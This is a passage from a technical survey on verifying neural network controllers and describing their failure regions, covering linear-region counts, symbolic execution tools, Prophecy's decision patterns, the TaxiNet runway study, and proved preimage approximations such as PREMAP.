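| VCAS | 4 | 5 of 25 neurons | 4 × 10³⁷ | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 6 of 50 neurons | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 2 × 10³⁸ |

A computer could easily list 7,547 regions. For the standard VCAS and ACAS Xu networks, the bound is far lower than 2ⁿ but still much higher than the number of regions anyone could list.

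These bounds are upper limits on the number of regions that any choice of weights could produce, and trained networks may have far fewer. Lower bounds on the maximum can't be used to estimate a trained network's count either because, according to *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), researchers obtain them by choosing weights specifically to create many regions.

The average number of regions over random weights is more informative. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier work by Hanin and Rolnick, who showed that before training this average is at most the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs, regardless of depth. In their experiments, the bound remained tight during training. For ACAS Xu it would be 300⁵, or about 2.4 trillion.

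Cohan and colleagues also trained neural controllers for four simulated robots, using networks of 18 shapes with 32 to 192 neurons. They followed each robot's path through its state space and counted exactly how often it crossed from one linear region into another. The number of crossings per unit of distance was roughly proportional to the number of neurons, so a network with 192 neurons would have about six times as many as one with 32. Deeper networks had slightly more. For one of the robots, a running "half-cheetah", training increased the crossings along a fixed path by about 50 per cent, so it did not create vast numbers of extra regions where the robot spends its time. These counts are along a line, and the number of regions in the whole state space grows much faster with network size.

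For whole networks, Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, estimated the number of regions by sampling activation patterns. Their method was considerably faster than exact counting and gave values of a similar order of magnitude. Stargalla and colleagues proved that exact counting is intractable in general, even for one hidden layer. Even an exact count would not be enough to describe the failure region, because each failing region also needs its own condition.

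### Why the condition for one region is hard to read

The path condition for a single ACAS Xu region has 300 inequalities. Each has a constant and up to five weights, one each for the distance to the intruder, the two angles and the two speeds. Describing one region can therefore take up to 1,800 numbers, not counting the inequalities that compare the advisories' scores. A solver can remove redundant inequalities, as in the example where six conditions reduce to two, but the remaining ones still combine the inputs.

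The braking example hides this problem because its weights are all 1 or −1 and its second neuron ignores the gap. Training would be more likely to produce something like

u = ReLU(0.97v − 1.04d + 1.9) − ReLU(1.02v − 0.03d − 8.1).

With both neurons on, the new gap is 10 − 1.05v − 0.01d. The condition "speed above 10" has become "1.05 times the speed plus 0.01 times the gap is above 10". A reader would probably ignore the gap term, and here the error would be small. But the description would no longer be exact, and in a network with hundreds of neurons, many small terms can add up to a large effect.

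The hidden neurons don't help, because training doesn't give them meaningful names like `isValidCardNumber` in the credit card example. A person could call the first neuron in the braking example "too close for this speed", but only because its formula is simple enough to interpret.

### Activation functions without branches

Some networks use a smooth activation function such as tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. A tanh neuron has no `if`, so the translated program has a single path that every input follows. The difficulty is instead in checking the assertion, which becomes an inequality with nested tanh terms. Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, list the lack of well-developed solvers for such non-linear constraints among the main obstacles to this approach.

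Splitting a smooth network into affine pieces doesn't work either, at least not exactly. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, illustrate this with the function x². No stretch of its graph is straight, so no finite set of affine pieces can reproduce it. The same is true of tanh. Some functions of several inputs are affine along particular lines. For example, sin²x₁ + cos²x₂ equals 1 everywhere on the line x₁ = x₂. But a typical tanh controller won't have such a line where an engineer needs it.

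An engineer could replace tanh with "hard tanh", which consists of three straight pieces. The network then has a finite number of branch combinations again, now up to 3ⁿ, but the description is exact only for the replacement network.

### DeepCheck and NeuroSPF: one path at a time

Because the number of paths is large, Gopinath and colleagues followed only those taken by chosen inputs. Their 2018 tool, DeepCheck, analysed a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The network takes images of 784 pixels, has four layers of ten neurons after the input, and classified 92 per cent of images correctly.

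As DeepCheck runs the translated program on an image, it tracks how each neuron's value depends on each pixel. It starts with the first layer's weights, combines them in later layers, and sets a neuron's weights to zero when that neuron is off. The score for each digit is then a weighted sum of the pixels, and the weights show which pixels matter most to the decision, as long as the activation pattern stays the same.

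DeepCheck can also search for a pixel that changes the network's answer. It treats one pixel as unknown and fixes the other 783 at their actual values, so the path condition has only one variable. A solver then looks for a value that keeps the activation pattern but gives another digit the highest score. Gopinath and colleagues tried this on ten training images, one of each digit, and found at least one such pixel in every image. The 7 had 47 of them, while the 2, 3 and 6 had one each. Changing one pixel of the 3 to black made the network classify it as an 8.

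Each of these results describes a very small part of the failure region, since it covers only part of a line through a 784-dimensional space, inside one linear region. A pixel that DeepCheck reports as harmless may still cause an error, because a larger change could switch a neuron on or off and enter a region that the tool didn't examine. Even for this restricted search, Gopinath and colleagues report that a straightforward method could take considerable time to build the condition for a single path, and that one unknown pixel was enough to strain a modern solver, so they simplified the conditions before giving them to the solver.

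Another limitation of this work is that the network's inputs were pixels. A predicate such as "pixel 489 is above 0.6" would be hard to interpret because a single pixel has no meaning of its own. Controllers are better suited to readable path conditions than image classifiers because inputs such as speed and distance are meaningful individually.

Several of the same researchers took a more general approach in *NeuroSPF* (Usman, Noller and colleagues, 2021). They translate neural networks into Java and analyse them with Symbolic PathFinder, an existing symbolic execution engine for Java programs. In their demonstration, they treated one pixel in an image of an 8 as unknown. After 54 seconds, the tool found that raising the pixel from 0 to 218, on a scale up to 255, changed the network's answer to 9.

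Running a network inside a symbolic execution engine is slow even without many unknown inputs. Usman and colleagues timed the classification of 100 images by a network with 890,000 parameters. Keras, a standard library for neural networks, took 0.1 seconds, while NeuroSPF took 32 minutes. An unmodified version of the engine failed to finish within an hour. Usman and colleagues expected that making all the inputs unknown would probably not scale without specialised heuristics.

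### SyReNN: every path on a two-dimensional slice

Sotoudeh and Thakur follow all the paths, but only for a two-dimensional slice of the input space. Their tool, SyReNN, starts with a polygon, such as all positions of an intruder around an aircraft, with the intruder's heading and both speeds fixed. It passes the polygon through the network one layer at a time. If a neuron is on in one part of a polygon and off in another, the tool cuts the polygon along the line where the neuron switches. The network is affine on each final polygon, so straight lines separate the parts of that polygon that receive different advisories.

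Joining all the parts with the same advisory gives that advisory's weakest precondition on the slice, here the exact set of inputs that lead to it. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed this for eight slices of an ACAS Xu network. Each slice contained between 30,769 and 38,965 linear regions and took 10 to 13 seconds to compute.

The worst-case bounds are far higher than these counts. For two inputs, the upper bound for six layers of 50 neurons is about 4 × 10¹⁸. The average-case bound is 300², or 90,000, which is within a factor of three of every measured count. The average-case bound may not be as accurate for all five inputs, but this match suggests that trillions of regions is a more realistic guess for the full network than 10³⁸.

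Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared SyReNN with a method based on DeepPoly, which encloses the network's output between two affine functions. The DeepPoly method can find inputs that certainly receive an advisory, but it misses others. Splitting each slice into 10,000 cells made it more precise but took 128 to 153 seconds, more than ten times as long as the exact computation. DeepPoly was designed for yes-or-no questions about small regions with many input dimensions, so a large two-dimensional slice suits SyReNN better.

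People can use SyReNN's results because they can see them on a plot. With one colour per advisory, tens of thousands of polygons form a few large areas. One plot shows a band behind the aircraft and to its left where the network advises a weak left turn towards the intruder. Sotoudeh and Thakur removed the band by changing five of the network's weights. The band's edge would be harder to describe in words, because it is a single straight line inside each linear region but can bend whenever it enters another. The failure region in the braking example has two sloping or horizontal edges inside the domain because its boundary passes through two linear regions.

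Each map also covers only one value of each fixed input. To cover ten headings, and ten speeds for each of the two aircraft, an engineer would need 1,000 maps. At 12 seconds each, SyReNN could compute them in a little over three hours, but nobody could absorb them all, and the network could still fail between the values mapped.

SyReNN can also analyse a closed loop if the controller's state has only two variables. Sotoudeh and Thakur gave it an hour to check each of three small controllers. It found a failure of a pendulum controller at the 51st step, and it verified 25 steps for a quadcopter and 13 for a satellite. Reluplex, an earlier solver for ReLU networks, completed 2, 6 and 4 steps respectively. The number of paths grows with every step because the same network runs again after each action.

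### Later work: partial trees, Transformers and verifiers

Schlüter and Nolte concluded that exploring every path is almost always infeasible for networks of practical interest. They extended their decision trees so that an engineer can choose which branches to expand. If a branch stops partway through the network, its leaf describes the output of a hidden layer, and the rest of the network remains unanalysed. Such a tree can describe a few paths exactly, but it can't show that the unexplored ones are safe.

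Others used symbolic execution mainly to generate tests. Concolic ("concrete" plus "symbolic") testing runs a program on an actual input and records its path condition, then negates one part of that condition and solves for an input that takes a different branch. Early concolic tools for neural networks, such as DeepConcolic, tried to activate as many neurons as possible. In *Concolic Testing on Inference Decision Logic of Neural Network Models*, Hong, Yu and colleagues instead start with the branches likely to have the most influence on the output. They also extend the technique to Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

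Their Transformers were tiny, with one or two attention layers and at most 103,795 parameters, and classified small pictures of clothing. The tool had an hour to change the predicted class by altering one or two pixels. On the one-layer network with one unknown pixel, it succeeded for 67 of 100 images, compared with 65 when branches were processed in the order they arose. With two unknown pixels, it succeeded for only 6 of 31 images. Any one-pixel solution also works with two unknown pixels, because the second can stay unchanged, so the drop probably occurred because larger constraints are harder to solve and is little evidence of how robust the network is. On the two-layer network, processing branches in order found 11 errors, while the two versions of the influence-based method found 7 or 8.

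Some constraints in the final layers exceeded a gigabyte. The attention layers also contain exponentials, which the solver couldn't handle, so Hong and colleagues replaced them with their values for the current input. As a result, the tool can miss errors. Any error it reports is real, because it reruns the original network on each new input. Hong and colleagues don't claim to cover all paths, and the tool finds individual inputs with a changed label rather than a condition that describes a set of them.

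Path conditions have also been a starting point for explaining individual decisions. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) builds explanations from a chosen subset of the hidden neurons. Different subsets can produce different explanations of the same input, so an engineer has to choose which one to show.

Modern verification tools still search a tree of on/off choices for neurons, but they skip most of it. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method, branch and bound, in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*. Each node in the tree fixes some neurons as on or off and leaves the others open. The tool then computes bounds on the remaining values. If the bounds show that a neuron is always on or always off, the tool doesn't need to split it into two cases. In the braking example, both neurons are on for all speeds above 10 and gaps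 below 12, so a verifier can prove that this whole box fails without splitting either neuron.

But a verifier normally stops as soon as it finds one input that violates the property, leaving the remaining branches unexplored, as Elsaleh and colleagues explain. To describe the failure region, a method has to continue after the first failure or find conditions that cover many linear regions at once. Prophecy, a tool from some of the researchers behind DeepCheck, finds such conditions by leaving neurons out of the activation pattern.

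## Shortening activation patterns and naming features in images

Rößler and colleagues shortened the path condition of an ordinary program by testing which of its constraints mattered, basing each removal on one new run. Prophecy, which Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, similarly shortens the activation pattern of a neural network, but uses a solver to check each removal for every possible input.

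The user first chooses an output property, such as "the network advises a strong left turn". Prophecy then looks for a decision pattern that ensures the output has this property for every input that fits the pattern. A decision pattern lists some neurons as on or off and leaves the others free. If the chosen property is a violation, the pattern describes part of the failure region.

### Dropping neurons while the proof holds

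The algorithm, called iterative relaxation, works backwards through the network:

1. Run the network on one input that has the output property, and record its full activation pattern.
2. Ask the solver whether every input with this pattern has the property. If not, stop, and return the pattern together with the output property as an extra condition.
3. Otherwise, free all the neurons in the last hidden layer and ask again. Continue towards the input, one layer at a time, until the solver finds a counterexample.
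4. Restore the layer that caused the counterexample. Free its neurons one by one, and keep a neuron's condition only if the proof fails without it.

In the braking example, the output is the new gap and the starting point is the safe state d = 5, v = 7, where the first neuron is on and the second is off. The new gap is always 2 metres under this pattern, so the solver can prove that the pattern is safe. Freeing both neurons would allow crashes, so the algorithm restores them and tries freeing each in turn. It can free the first, because the car keeps at least 2 metres whenever the second neuron is off, but it can't free the second. The remaining pattern, "the second neuron is off", means "the speed is at most 8" and covers 74 per cent of the safe states.

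The algorithm does less well when it starts from the failing state d = 5, v = 12. Both neurons are on there, but they are also on at d = 5, v = 9, which is safe. The algorithm therefore stops at step 2 and returns the full path condition from the previous section, v > 8, d < v + 2 and v > 10, which covers 86 per cent of the failure region. A decision pattern alone can describe failures only where they fill whole linear regions, but here the second neuron switches on at a speed of 8 while the crashes begin above 10.

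Iterative relaxation needs at most one solver call per layer plus one for each neuron in the largest layer, or about 56 calls for an ACAS Xu network. But the resulting pattern keeps every neuron in the layers before the one where the proof failed, so it can still be long. Gopinath and colleagues list 22 patterns, each with between 11 and 100 conditions, for a digit-recognition network with ten layers of ten neurons. One of the shortest fits 3,904 of the 60,000 training images, while the longest fits only one.

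### Learning patterns from many inputs

Prophecy can also look for patterns within a single hidden layer, without constraining the neurons in earlier layers. It runs the network on a large set of inputs and records which neurons in that layer are on and whether each output has the property. It then trains a decision tree, which splits the inputs by one neuron at a time until the groups are as uniform as possible. Each path that ends in a group with only one outcome becomes a candidate pattern. A pattern's support is the number of inputs in the dataset that fit it.

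Nothing has been proved up to this point, but the solver can check a candidate with a single call. If the solver finds a counterexample, Prophecy adds conditions on all the neurons that have the same status in every supporting input. If that fails too, Prophecy fixes the whole layer to the pattern of one input, and it discards the candidate if this last check fails. Users can also skip the solver and measure how often the pattern holds on new data.

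In both variants, a successful proof shows only that the pattern is sufficient for the output property, not that it is necessary.

Gopinath and colleagues tried the decision-tree variant on one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, using 384,221 inputs. Learning the patterns took about 45 seconds per layer, or four and a half minutes in total. These are the results for the fifth layer:

| Advisory | Patterns found | Support of the largest pattern |
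|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 834 | about 109,000 |
| Weak left | 776 | 120 |
| Weak right | 1,139 | 1,324 |
| Strong left | 1,745 | 2,097 |
| Strong right | 1,590 | 2,133 |

One pattern fits more than a quarter of all the inputs, but it describes the easy case where no turn is needed. The 776 patterns for a weak left turn together fit 3,742 inputs, an average of fewer than five each, so a list like this is closer to a catalogue of examples than to a description.

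The solver confirmed even the large pattern in 5 minutes, but only after Gopinath and colleagues had extended it to constrain 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. In the input space, the pattern is a union of many polytopes. The researchers extracted 3,600 of these from a sample of the supporting inputs and proved each one separately, in about a minute on average.

The patterns were more useful as intermediate steps in other proofs. To show that all inputs in some region receive "clear of conflict", Gopinath and colleagues first proved that every input matching the layer-five pattern receives that advisory, then that every input in the region matches the pattern. This cut one proof from 31 minutes to 7. Another proof, which Reluplex alone could not finish in 12 hours, became a set of parallel jobs, the longest of which took 2 hours and 10 minutes.

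*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a newer version that can compare a neuron's value with any threshold, not just zero. In the braking example, "the first neuron is on and the second is above 2" now implies a crash without the extra output condition. The newer version's proofs are also narrower. It first tries to prove the rule within a box around the supporting inputs. If this fails, it shrinks the problem, first to one set of neuron values and finally to a single input, where the proof always succeeds. A rule reported as proved may therefore have been proved for anything from a large region to a single input.

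### From neurons back to distances and speeds

Controllers have few inputs, so a decision pattern can be translated into input ranges that an engineer understands. Gopinath and colleagues do this by fitting a box inside one of the pattern's polytopes. An optimiser finds lower and upper limits for each input that maximise the sum of the interval widths while every corner of the box still satisfies all the polytope's inequalities.

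One box for ACAS Xu covers intruders between 31,900 and 37,976 feet away, at an angle of 96 to 144 degrees from the aircraft's nose, when the aircraft flies at 414 to 507 feet per second. The network's advisory is "clear of conflict". Experts on the system confirmed that this was right and said the rule was new to them. But the box also requires an intruder speed of exactly 300 feet per second and a relative heading of exactly −2.83 radians. Of 20 further boxes in the paper's appendix, 18 fix at least one input at a single value, so they have no volume.

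The optimiser's goal is a large total width, which allows boxes that have no width in some dimensions. For the failing states in the braking example with v > 10 and d < v + 2, the box with speeds from 10 to 15 and gaps from 0 to 12 has a total width of 5 + 12 = 17. A box with a speed of exactly 15 and gaps from 0 to 17 has the same total width, although it is only a line. Gopinath and colleagues also keep each interval within the range of the supporting inputs, so if these inputs all have the same heading, the box contains only that heading.

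Another method starts from a single input and removes the variables that don't affect the output. For an intruder 48,608 feet directly behind the aircraft with a certain heading, the solver showed that the advisory was always "clear of conflict", whatever the two speeds. The experts also confirmed this rule, which is easy to read but covers only one distance and one pair of angles.

These examples all describe what the network does correctly. To describe a failure, Gopinath and colleagues took an image of a 1 that the digit network classified as a 2. They extracted its activation pattern and fitted a box, which contained many more images with the same error. The box consists of 784 pixel intervals, so they displayed it as two images, one showing each pixel's lowest value and the other its highest.

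### The runway-following network

In *Case Study*, Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues applied Prophecy to an industrial research network, called TaxiNet in related papers, that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a runway. The network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. A separate controller uses these estimates to steer.

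The researchers had 13,885 images labelled with the true distance and angle. They used three definitions of a correct estimate, which required the distance to be within 1 metre of the true value, the angle to be within 5 degrees, or both. They then learned patterns from the last three hidden layers, which have 100, 50 and 10 neurons. Of the patterns with a support of at least 10 images, 396 were for correct estimates and 418 were for violations.

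A pattern for correct distance estimates had a support of 1,792 images. For violations, the largest support was 403 images for distance (3 per cent of the dataset) and 558 for the angle (4 per cent). On 2,777 new images, the best patterns for correct estimates had very good precision, and the best patterns for violations had precision above 70 per cent. Precision and recall correspond to purity and coverage, but are counted over test inputs instead of measured by volume.

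The solver, Marabou, couldn't handle this network's convolutions and smooth activation functions, so Kadron and colleagues proved nothing about it, but they obtained proofs for TinyNet, a much smaller ReLU network for the same task, which reduces each image to 128 brightness values. They grouped consecutive images that shared a pattern, drew a box around each group, and used Marabou to check whether the estimated distance stayed within 10 metres for every input in the box that fits the pattern. Marabou proved this for 33 of 111 sequences of at least five images. Some of the proofs held for the whole box, without requiring the pattern. They obtained no proofs for random sequences that didn't share a pattern.

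These proofs concern only the size of the estimate. An aircraft could be 9 metres off the line while the network outputs zero, and the property would still hold. A solver can't check that an estimate is correct, because no formula gives the true position of the aircraft for every possible image.

### What "neuron 53 is off" describes

The pattern with a support of 1,792 has only five conditions, which require neurons 53, 33, 71, 64 and 67 in the first of the three layers to be off. One of the patterns for violations has seven conditions, and the first requires neuron 53 to be on. These patterns are short, but an engineer can't tell from them whether the network has trouble with shadows, worn paint or low sun, and so can't use them to decide what training images to add or when to keep the aircraft parked.

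A runtime guard can use such a pattern even if no one has interpreted it. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes such guards for TaxiNet. One violation rule matched 755 of 5,554 images, and the network's estimate was wrong on every one of them. The rule came from these same images, so the perfect score doesn't show how the guard would perform on new ones.

An engineer can trace a controller's neurons back to distances and speeds, but TaxiNet's inputs are 216,000 pixel values. To try to show what a pattern responds to, Kadron and colleagues adapted GradCAM++, a method that highlights the pixels with the most influence on a chosen part of a network, and applied it to the neurons in the pattern. For the five-neuron pattern, it highlighted the area between the aircraft's nose and the centre line, which experts expected the network to use. When they applied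 the method directly to the distance estimate, it highlighted most of the image.

Kadron and colleagues also averaged the highlights over consecutive images with the same pattern, since a single image may have peculiarities of its own. The results for violations were harder to interpret. In one sequence, the highlights fell on a blue line, which they think probably confused the network. In another sequence with the same pattern, nothing stood out, and they suggest that the network had no distinct feature to go by. These different explanations of the same pattern both rely on people's interpretation of the images.

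Such a guess needs to be tested by changing only the suspected feature in the scene. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports such a test for tyre marks. The researchers added a mark to the simulated runway and varied its position and appearance. The effect on TaxiNet was negligible, so they dropped the mark from their experiments.

### Giving neurons the names of features

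Another approach is to label the images first. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Gopinath et al., 2023) uses Prophecy's decision trees to predict features that people have marked in each image, such as a shadow or a skid mark. The resulting rules have the form "if these neurons have these values, a shadow is present".

The original study used 450 labelled images for TaxiNet and 4,000 for YOLOv4-Tiny, which detects objects in driving scenes. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, set those results beside their own for handwritten digits:

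| Network | Average precision | Average recall | Average conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 77% | 62% | 3.5 |
| YOLOv4-Tiny | 74% | 32% | 18.1 |
| Digits | 99.6% | 60% | 23.4 |

The TaxiNet rules vary widely around their average. The rule for "shadow present" has three conditions, a precision of 100 per cent and a recall of 69 per cent. The rule for "no skid marks" was wrong every time it applied to a test image.

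*Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) raises recall by joining the ten best rules for a feature with "or". The paper reports that recall rose by about 26 per cent on digits and 31 per cent on lymphoma images, while precision fell by less than 1 per cent. The drawback is again length. If the ten rules are about as long as the best single rules, a description of one digit has more than 200 conditions.

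A rule for "shadow present" also doesn't show that shadows cause errors. The rule for light skid marks in TaxiNet had a precision of 93 per cent and a recall of 95 per cent, so the network's neurons clearly register them. Yet the simulated tyre mark barely affected how well the aircraft followed the line. The two studies may have used different versions of the network, but the example shows why a description of failures needs separate evidence linking the feature to the error.

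### Rules over the variables of a scene

In *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) avoid the naming problem by generating the images themselves. Their program, written in Scenic, a language for describing random scenes, chooses the time of day, the weather, and the position, model and colour of each car. The video game Grand Theft Auto V then turns each scene into an image. Every image therefore comes with a short list of named variables, which a rule can use instead of pixels or neurons.

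They tested SqueezeDet, a network that draws boxes around cars, in four scenarios:

1. A car intrudes over a traffic island.
2. One car hides another at a junction.
3. Three cars merge in front of a low sun.
4. A car cuts in while an oncoming car strays over the middle line.

For each scenario, they generated 950 scenes for learning and 950 for testing. An image counted as a failure if the detector's score, which penalises missed cars and false detections, was 0.8 or lower.

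They learned rules with decision trees and with anchors, a method that starts from one example and looks for conditions under which similar examples almost always have the same outcome. They then added the best rule to the Scenic program, so that it generated only scenes that fit the rule.

| Scenario | Correct detections, all scenes | Correct, with success rule | Failures, all scenes | Failures, with failure rule |
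|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic island | 65.3% | 89.4% | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| Hidden car | 72.3% | 82.3% | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| Merging cars | 61.7% | 79.4% | 38.3% | 83.4% |
| Cutting in | 89.6% | 96.2% | 10.4% | 57.3% |

The success rates with a rule come from the 950 test scenes, and the failure rates from 500 new images generated for each rule.

In the traffic-island scenario, the detector does well when the other car's x coordinate is at least −198.1. Using the camera's position, Kim and colleagues worked out that this means the car is more than 11 metres away. The failure rule applies when the car is a particular model, the Pranger, is within 8.84 metres, and meets another limit on the x coordinate. An engineer can act on this finding, which is surprising because one would expect a detector to do better with nearby cars.

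The failure rule for the car cutting in is less convincing. It specifies the models of three cars and limits the green and blue in one car's paint and the red in another's. Each condition is readable, but together they look more like a description of a few images that happened to fail than a cause of the failures.

A rule with a high failure rate can also cover few of the failures. The traffic-island program picks the car's model evenly from 14, so a rule about one model applies to at most one scene in 14. Even if 87.2 per cent of those scenes fail, the rule covers at most 18 per cent of all failures. If the cutting-in program picks models the same way, the three models named in its rule occur together in one scene in 2,744, and the rule's colour conditions reduce that further. Kim and colleagues found that the failure rules had very low recall on the test scenes, in some cases zero. They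 also state that the best failure rules cover 69 to 96 per cent of the original feature space, which is hard to reconcile with rules this narrow.

Failures are hard to learn partly because a good network provides few examples. Kim and colleagues split the training labels by the activation patterns that Prophecy found. This produced the best success rule in all four scenarios, but in three of them the best failure rule came from treating the network as a black box. Gopinath and colleagues had a similar problem in 2025 with CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. From 400 correctly classified and 97 misclassified images of cars and trucks, Prophecy learned a failure rule with three conditions. The rule was perfect on the training images, but on the test images its precision was 36 per cent and its recall 8 per cent. The rule for correct answers had a precision of 67 per cent. The published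 percentages imply a test set of 100 correct and 49 incorrect images, so calling every image correct would give the same precision.

Rules over scene variables can also miss a cause that none of the variables describe. In the hidden-car scenario, the game sometimes placed pedestrians near the camera, although the Scenic program contained none, and the detector often mistook them for cars. The game provided no data about the pedestrians, so no rule could include them. Kim and colleagues suspect this is why the anchor method did poorly there. They also kept the camera's position and direction fixed in each scenario, which makes patterns easier to find than they would be on the road.

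SqueezeDet is a perception module, not a controller. If it misses a car in one image, the vehicle may still detect the car a moment later or already be braking for another reason. To describe a controller's failures in the same vocabulary, researchers have to label each scene by what the vehicle goes on to do. The simulated TaxiNet tests in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* do this by checking whether the aircraft stays within 1.5 metres of the centre line for the whole run.

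## Computing the set of unsafe inputs with proofs

Most of the rules in the previous section came from sampled images and had no proof. Another group of methods works with a controller's numerical inputs. These methods start from the unsafe outputs and compute their preimage, which is the set of inputs that the network maps to them. The part of this preimage within the permitted range of inputs is the failure region for a single decision.

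If the output in the braking example is the new gap, the unsafe outputs are the negative gaps, and the predicate found earlier, v > 10 and d < 2v − 8, describes their preimage. For an ACAS Xu network, a user might ask for the inputs on which "strong left" scores highest. Four linear conditions define the corresponding output set, each requiring "strong left" to score higher than one of the other advisories.

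Forets and Schilling (2023) recall an old result in *The inverse problem for neural networks*. If the conditions on the output are linear, an algorithm can compute the preimage under a ReLU network, which is a union of sets bounded by linear inequalities. An exact description of the unsafe inputs therefore always exists in this case, but it may be far too long to compute or read.

### Why computing the exact set is hard

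Finding one violating input is an NP-complete problem, and no known algorithm solves such problems quickly on every large case. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari et al., 2023) proves that counting all the violating inputs is #P-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any other problem in #P. This class consists of counting problems, such as counting the ways to set the variables in a logical formula that make it true.

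The proof uses an earlier construction that turns a logical formula into a network with a safety property. Each assignment that makes the formula true corresponds to exactly one violating input, so a fast method for counting violating inputs would also count the satisfying assignments of any formula. The proof needs this one-to-one match because the counting version of an NP-complete problem isn't automatically #P-complete.

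Describing the failure region exactly is at least as hard. One method repeatedly splits the inputs or the neurons until every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, but Marzari and colleagues point out that the number of splits can grow exponentially in the worst case. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that verifying a property can be challenging even for a small network, and that counting every violation is harder still.

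These results concern the worst case. A network built to encode a logical puzzle differs greatly from one trained to brake, and a particular trained controller may have a manageable preimage. But unless widely held assumptions in computer science are wrong, no method can be both exact and fast on every network. Researchers therefore compute the exact set only for small networks, and otherwise use proved approximations or statistical guarantees.

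### Working backwards through the layers

Matoba and Fleuret (2020), in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, compute the exact set one layer at a time, starting from the output. They need two rules:

- A layer of weighted sums computes y = Wx + c. If its output must satisfy Ay ≤ b, its input must satisfy AWx ≤ b − Ac. One polytope leads back to one polytope.
- A layer of n ReLUs needs a separate case for each combination of on and off. The conditions stay linear in each case, so one polytope leads back to as many as 2ⁿ.

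In the braking example, the method finds the same two pieces as symbolic execution, which works forwards from the inputs. The pieces are v > 10 where both neurons are on, and d < 2v − 8 where only the second is on.

The number of cases multiplies in deeper networks. One layer of 50 neurons can turn a single polytope into 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, and the method has to carry each one back through the earlier layers. Many of these polytopes are empty, but the method still has to rule them out.

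Matoba and Fleuret applied their method to a simplified collision avoidance system with three inputs (two horizontal distances and the angle between the aircraft) and five advisories. They plotted the exact area for each advisory at one fixed angle. Dividing the input space into cells, as Katz and colleagues did for VCAS, causes errors wherever a cell crosses a boundary between advisories. With 40 divisions per input, at least 5.1 per cent of cells cross one. With 200 divisions per input (8 million cells), the figure is still 1.0 per cent. These errors can grow when an analysis follows the aircraft over many steps. Exact preimages avoid them. Matoba and Fleuret believed that computing a preimage would take about as much computation as verifying a single property, but they had not proved this.

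The exact method can handle the small VCAS networks, which have a single hidden layer of 21 neurons. In *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)*, the exact preimage of an advisory consisted of 131 polytopes on average. An under-approximation used 12 and was computed 564 times faster on average.

### Enclosing one ReLU between two lines

The faster methods replace each ReLU by two straight lines, one below its graph and one above. Suppose the sum h that enters a neuron always lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on and its output is h. If u is at most 0, it is always off and its output is 0. Otherwise the neuron is unstable, and its output satisfies

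αh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, at h = l and h = u. The lower line passes through zero, and the choice of α sets its slope.

The second neuron in the braking example has h = v − 8. Speeds run from 0 to 15, so h runs from −8 to 7 and the upper line is 7(h + 8)/15, which simplifies to 7v/15.

| Speed | h | True output | Lower line, α = 0 | Lower line, α = 1 | Upper line |
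|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 2.33 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.73 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 5.60 |
| 15 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7.00 |

With α = 1, the lower line is exact when the neuron is on and too low when it is off, and α = 0 reverses this. The upper line has its largest error at h = 0, where the neuron switches.

### From lines to inner and outer polytopes

These lines can be combined into bounds for the whole network. Let s be the distance by which the car would overshoot the wall:

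s = v − d − ReLU(v − d + 2) + ReLU(v − 8).

The car fails when s is above zero. For a lower bound on s, use the upper line for the first neuron, because the formula subtracts its output, and the lower line for the second. The first neuron's sum runs from −18 to 17, so its upper line is 17(v − d + 20)/35. With α = 1 for the second neuron, this gives

s ≥ (53v − 18d − 620)/35.

Whenever 53v − 18d is above 620, the car certainly hits the wall. This inequality and the permitted ranges define an inner polytope, an under-approximation of the failure region. It covers only 19 per cent of the region and leaves out the failing state d = 5, v = 12. The result depends heavily on α. With α = 0, the condition would have been v − d > 18.9, which no permitted state satisfies.

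Swapping the lines gives an upper bound on s. With α = 0 for the first neuron, the bound is s ≤ (22v − 15d)/15, so a failure requires 22v > 15d. This inequality defines an outer polytope that contains every failure and has a purity of 51 per cent.

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same construction for networks of any depth, carrying the lines back from the output to the input one layer at a time. If the output set has several conditions, it bounds each one separately and joins the results with "and". The inner polytope is correct because the true value is above zero wherever the lower bound is, and the outer one is correct because the upper bound is above zero wherever the true value is.

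The construction also works for other activation functions that two lines can enclose, including S-shaped ones. A tanh controller cannot be described exactly by finitely many affine pieces, but the construction can still produce proved inner and outer polytopes for it.

### Bounding and splitting in turn

A single polytope is usually a poor fit, so PREMAP divides the input space and computes a polytope for each part:

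1. Compute an inner or outer polytope for each new region. Adjust the α values to make an inner polytope as large as possible or an outer one as small as possible.
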